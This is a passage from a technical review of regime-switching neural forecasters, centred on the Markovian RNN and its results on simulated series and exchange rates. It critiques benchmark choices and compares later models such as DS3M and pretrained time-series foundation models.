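Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at zero, with W = 0.5 and U = 1. An observation of 1 moves it to 0.76. If zeros follow, it falls to 0.36 and then 0.18, so the observation keeps some influence for a few periods. An observation of 2 would have moved it to 0.96, much less than twice as far. Without tanh, the forecast would be a fixed weighted sum of past values, as in a linear model.

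A plain recurrent network can respond to regimes because its hidden state can record unusual behavior in recent values. Adding explicit regimes is useful only if the resulting model does better than the plain network.

### Separate weights for each regime

In the Markovian network, each regime k has its own W and U, while V is the same for all:

hₖ,ₜ = tanh(Wₖhₜ₋₁ + Uₖxₜ)

The network then averages these hidden states, weighting each by the filtered probability of its regime. The forecast is linear in the hidden state, so it equals the regimes' separate forecasts averaged with the same weights. Every regime starts the next period from the averaged hidden state, which keeps the number of histories to track from multiplying, much as Gray's shortcut does for switching GARCH.

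The standard switching forecast first multiplies the filtered probabilities by the transition matrix. Ilhan and colleagues leave out that step. The omission makes little difference when regimes last long, but if they tended to alternate, most of the weight would go to the wrong regime.

Once the next value is known, the Hamilton filter updates the probabilities. The likelihood of each regime comes from a normal curve centred on that regime's forecast, with a variance Rₖ that depends on its recent errors eₖ:

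new Rₖ = (1 − β) × old Rₖ + βeₖ²

Suppose that in regime 1 the next value equals the current value plus a shock, and in regime 2 it equals −0.9 times the current value plus a shock. Suppose also that the network has learned both rules, the current value is 0.2, and regimes 1 and 2 have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The two rules give forecasts of 0.20 and −0.18, and weighting them by these probabilities gives a combined forecast of about 0.16.

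The next value is −0.15, an error of −0.35 for regime 1 and 0.03 for regime 2. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, and each regime has a 98% chance of continuing, the probability of regime 2 rises from 10% to 97%. With β at 0.7, the standard deviation for regime 1 triples from 0.10 to 0.30, so a similar error next time would lower that regime's probability less.

Hamilton's model estimates its variance from the whole sample, but here the variance depends mostly on the last few errors. The best values of β ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the last two errors carry 99% of the weight. One lucky forecast can make a regime's variance tiny, after which an ordinary error counts as strong evidence against that regime. Ilhan and colleagues acknowledge that a high β can make the forecasts oscillate, while a low one delays recognition of a switch.

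### Training by gradient descent

Ilhan and colleagues use gradient descent instead of EM, which lets them adjust all the weights together. After each forecast, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the squared error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training stops when the error on a separate stretch of data has not improved for 20 passes.

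The program also adjusts the transition probabilities in this way. To make each row sum to one, it exponentiates the entries and divides each result by the row's new total. The published algorithm applies this to the matrix itself at every step, which would gradually pull the probabilities towards equality. The actual program presumably stores unrestricted numbers and converts a copy to probabilities.

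Minimising squared error trains the network only for point forecasts. Ilhan and colleagues did not test its density forecasts, although switching models have a better record in density forecasting.

The network also has far more parameters than its rivals. For the Turkish lira, the best version had a hidden state of size 64 and three regimes, which required about 13,000 weights. The training data contained at most 2,200 daily observations.

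### Three simulated series

Each simulated series has 5,000 values. The first 3,000 are for training, the next 1,000 for choosing settings such as the number of regimes, and the last 1,000 for testing.

The first series alternates every 500 steps between the two rules in the example above. The second switches at random between two autoregressions with three lags, one with coefficients 0.95, 0.5 and −0.5 and the other with 0.95, −0.5 and 0.5. Its regimes last 500 and 250 steps on average. The third is a noisy sine wave whose period switches between 50 and 200 steps, and its regimes last 100 steps on average.

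The linear benchmark is ARIMA, an autoregression that can also include past shocks and work with changes instead of levels. Ilhan and colleagues call Hamilton's model "Switching ARIMA". MAE is the mean absolute error.

| Model | RMSE, alternating | RMSE, random switching | RMSE, sine wave | MAE, alternating | MAE, random switching | MAE, sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.136 | 0.228 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
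| Switching ARIMA | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| Kim-Nelson-Startz | 0.447 | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.155 | 0.114 |
| Filardo | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| Plain network | 0.193 | 0.146 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| Markovian network | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.091 |

Two of the older models were unlikely to forecast well here. Kim, Nelson and Startz designed theirs to describe changing variance, not to give point forecasts. Filardo's model allows the transition probabilities to vary, but in these series they were constant or the switches followed a fixed schedule.

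Linear equations cannot explain the poor results of switching ARIMA, because the first two series are linear within each regime. A pure sine wave with period P also obeys a linear rule with two lags:

sₜ₊₁ = 2cos(2π/P)sₜ − sₜ₋₁

This rule magnifies the noise when applied to noisy values and gives an RMSE of about 0.12. But a linear model with more lags, or with past shocks, can average out much of the noise.

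In the second series, a forecaster who always knew the regime would have an RMSE of 0.10, the standard deviation of the shocks. The published coefficients imply an RMSE of about 0.154 for a forecaster who always used the wrong regime's equation. Switching ARIMA did hardly better, at 0.148. Its form was right for this series, so its large error was probably due to poor estimation.

A more serious reason to doubt the results is that a forecast of no change should have a lower RMSE than the Markovian network on both series. By the published description, its RMSE should be about 0.12 on the second series and about 0.08 on the sine wave, or 0.09 if the wave jumps at each switch. Either the series or the scale of the errors differed from the description, or all six models did worse than predicting no change.

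The results also come from a single simulation of each series. The test data for the first series contain at most two switches. When regime 1 ends, its random walk is typically about 2.2 away from zero, and the next value is −0.9 times the last. A forecast that missed this switch by one step would typically add about 15 to the total squared error, more than the gap of 11 between switching ARIMA and the Markovian network. But one late forecast can't explain the gap in mean absolute error.

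### Three exchange rates

For the real data, Ilhan and colleagues took hourly exchange rates between the dollar and three other currencies from January 2010 to January 2020 and averaged them by day. The models forecast these daily averages and were tested on the last fifth of the data. The table gives errors in thousandths.

| Model | RMSE, euro | RMSE, pound | RMSE, lira | MAE, euro | MAE, pound | MAE, lira |
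|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.34 | 2.69 | 54.2 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 26.7 |
| Switching ARIMA | 2.28 | 2.53 | 53.4 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 26.3 |
| Kim-Nelson-Startz | 2.14 | 2.61 | 54.0 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 25.7 |
| Filardo | 2.37 | 2.47 | 52.9 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 25.0 |
| Plain network | 2.24 | 2.60 | 53.6 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 25.7 |
| Markovian network | 2.02 | 2.34 | 51.0 | 1.51 | 1.69 | 23.4 |

For every currency, the best linear regime model beat the plain network on both measures. Relative to ARIMA, the plain network cut the RMSE by 1% to 4%, the best linear regime model by 2% to 9%, and the Markovian network by 6% to 14%. Regimes therefore seem to have helped more than nonlinearity, although choosing the best of three linear models after seeing the results biases the comparison in their favor.

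Ilhan and colleagues call the improvements significant but report no significance tests. They also omit the random walk, the benchmark that regime models of exchange rates have often failed to beat. The Kim-Nelson-Startz model may be a rough substitute, though they do not give its exact specification. In its original form it has a constant mean, so for changes in an exchange rate it gives the same point forecast as a random walk with drift. The model beat ARIMA, switching ARIMA and the plain network on the euro.

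The missing benchmark is especially important because the forecasts are of daily averages. Even if the hourly rate is a true random walk, changes in its daily average have a correlation of about 0.25 from one day to the next, because a rise late in one day lifts the whole of the next day's average. A linear model can use this correlation to cut the RMSE by about 3% compared with predicting no change in the average. Using the last hourly rate of the day as the forecast would cut it by about 27%, without any ability to predict where the currency was going. This 27% reduction is larger than the Markovian network's gain over ARIMA on any of the three currencies.

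For the lira, the ranking on RMSE also depends heavily on a few days with large errors. The RMSE is more than twice the mean absolute error, whereas with normally distributed errors it would be about 1.25 times as large.

The journal version, *Markovian RNN* (2023), also reports gains over other recurrent networks and recent deep-learning methods. Later exchange-rate studies show why such comparisons should include a random walk. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), no machine-learning model beat a no-change forecast of the level of the US-Canadian rate at any horizon. Sönmez compared three recurrent networks on the dollar and the euro against the lira, and included a random walk and significance tests. No network was best in all three periods, one of which was fairly stable and two volatile.

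### Earlier and later networks with regimes

Researchers had used Markov chains to weight several forecasters before 2020. In a mixture of experts, each "expert" is a forecasting model and a gate sets the weights. Ilhan and colleagues cite a 1999 model by Liehr, Pawelzik and others, trained with EM, in which a hidden Markov chain was the gate for linear experts. They describe their own work as the first to combine recurrent networks with such a chain for forecasting.

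That is a first only in a narrow sense. *Deep Switching State Space Model (DS3M) for Nonlinear Time Series Forecasting* (Xu and Chen, 2021) lists several neural models with hidden discrete regimes, including a recurrent hidden semi-Markov model from 2016. Many of these models were designed mainly to divide a series into regimes.

Xu and Chen's own model, DS3M, adds a hidden continuous variable that moves at random. Its distribution depends on a recurrent network's summary of the past and on the current regime, which follows a Markov chain. The observation depends on all three. In a model of the unemployment rate, for example, the hidden variable could represent unobserved conditions in regional labour markets.

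With neural networks inside the model, the Hamilton filter can no longer compute the likelihood exactly. Xu and Chen therefore train a second network that processes the series backwards and approximates the smoothed probabilities. Training maximises a lower bound on the log likelihood, and the two are equal only if the approximation is exact.

The table gives RMSEs on six real data sets. One model it compares with DS3M is almost the same but has no regimes. The GRU is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its hidden state, and DSARF is another neural model with regimes.

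| Series | DS3M | No regimes | GRU | DSARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing in sleep apnoea | 1201 | 1806 | 1264 | 1557 |
| US unemployment rate | 0.75 | 2.01 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Hangzhou metro passengers | 32.53 | 33.80 | 38.42 | 34.81 |
| Seattle traffic speed | 4.16 | 4.34 | 4.18 | 4.44 |
| Pacific surface temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| French electricity demand | 2971 | 3642 | 4784 | 8805 |

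Adding regimes improved this kind of network on all six series, but the plain GRU came within 5% of DS3M on three of them, and Xu and Chen did not include a linear model or a no-change forecast. The gain for unemployment depends heavily on April 2020, when the rate jumped by about ten percentage points. Over the 240 test months, that jump would give a no-change forecast an RMSE of about 0.67 even if every other forecast were exact.

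More accurate regime forecasts did not always come with more accurate value forecasts. On a simulated series based on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path circles two centres in turn, DS3M forecast the correct regime 88% of the time and DSARF 79%, but DS3M had the higher RMSE, at 0.168 compared with 0.030. Xu and Chen attribute DSARF's lower error to its having the same form as the process that generated the data. On another simulated series, the estimated regimes lasted about eight steps on average, compared with a true average of 24.

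Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, found that DS3M's forecast intervals could be unreliable after sharp transitions. They replaced these intervals with ones based on the size of past errors. With a 90% target, the method raises its required coverage after each miss and lowers it by a ninth as much after each hit. The new intervals covered 89% to 91% of outcomes on three data sets. On the Lorenz series, though, they were four times as wide as the intervals from a network without regimes, which had about the same coverage. The method controls only average coverage, so intervals can still be too narrow in one regime and too wide in another.

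### Neural forecasters on data with known regimes

Simulated data can show whether neural networks learn regimes by themselves. In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of 50 related series, each with 2,000 time steps, under several settings, including five with Markov-switching regimes. They compared seven neural forecasters with several simple linear ones, including a one-lag autoregression and HAR, which uses averages over several past horizons. The table gives the average absolute error one step ahead, as a fraction of the data's standard deviation.

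| Regimes | One-lag autoregression | HAR | Best of seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.7839 | 0.7845 | 0.7848 |
| Frequent switches | 0.7808 | 0.7812 | 0.7822 |
| Subtle differences | 0.7801 | 0.7806 | 0.7855 |
| Strong differences | 0.7144 | 0.7126 | 0.7152 |
| Persistent | 0.6357 | 0.6365 | 0.6398 |

A linear model had the lowest error in every setting, although the best network was always within 1% of it. A network designed for data whose distribution shifts over time did worse, with an error 18% higher than the autoregression's when regimes were persistent. The networks might have caught up with more data, because their errors on regime-switching series were still falling steeply at the largest training sizes, unlike their errors on the other five types of series.

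Sun and colleagues did not include a Markov-switching forecaster, so their results do not show how much a correct regime model would have gained. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) measures such a gain in a different task, deciding which of several experts to rely on. With all parameters known, adding a switching model to a single-regime one cut the average cost by 43% on switching data, from 0.178 to 0.101, but raised it slightly on data without switches, from 0.114 to 0.116. These figures come from only three simulated paths of each type and do not include the effect of having to estimate the parameters.

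For density forecasts, the best type of network depended on the regimes. Sun and colleagues compared DeepAR and TSFlow. In this test, DeepAR predicted a single normal distribution with a changing width, while TSFlow can produce distributions with several peaks. TSFlow did better in the moderate setting, where uncertainty about the regime can give the distribution two peaks. DeepAR did better when regimes were persistent, with an error of 0.53 against TSFlow's 0.78 on a measure that covers the whole distribution.

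### Pretrained forecasting models

Since the Markovian network was introduced, some forecasters have stopped training a new network for each series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes pretrained, or "foundation", models, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast a new one from its history without re-estimation. The review compares three of these models on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark, and each had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline listed.

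Some of these models are trained on series with regimes. The training data of *TempoPFN* (2025) include simulated series that switch between two regimes, one usually calm and the other more volatile, with an 85% to 99.9% chance of staying in the current regime at each step. A network trained on enough such series could learn to recognise regimes without explicitly computing their probabilities.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen in a simple case. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on short sequences in which a linear relationship changed once at an unknown date. The best possible method makes a forecast for each candidate date and averages these forecasts, weighting each by how well its date explains the data so far. The trained transformers' errors were close to those of this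 method. The paper also proves that a transformer can approximate the method as closely as desired.

Even so, errors rose to almost ten times their usual level at the change, and the transformers needed several more observations to recover. The test was also easier than a Markov-switching problem because the sequence changed only once, so no earlier regime returned.

Tests of existing pretrained models show less consistent gains. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine processes. In one process, the level jumped by ten times the noise 70% of the way through the history, but none had recurring regimes. TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any setting, while every classical method's was at least 2.2 times the best in some setting. The classical methods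 failed worst on seasonal series with only two years of data, not on changes of regime. On 101 real macroeconomic series from after its training period, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the classical methods.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) found that three pretrained models matched or beat classical ones on a macroeconomic series with structural breaks. Their accuracy fell during rapid shocks but recovered faster. For volatility, where switching models have done best, *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 50 shares, currencies and futures. As a group, the pretrained models were no better than the econometric ones. Only the smallest had a lower average error than a simple linear model of log volatility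 at all three horizons, and the margin was narrow.

Knowing when a change will come helps pretrained models too. Dudley and colleagues forecast infectious diseases in Thailand three observations ahead, around changes in government policy. Adding the date of the policy change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it. All versions had the expected direction of the change, so the improvement came from the timing. A Markov-switching model could use the same dates by raising the probability of a switch when a policy takes effect.
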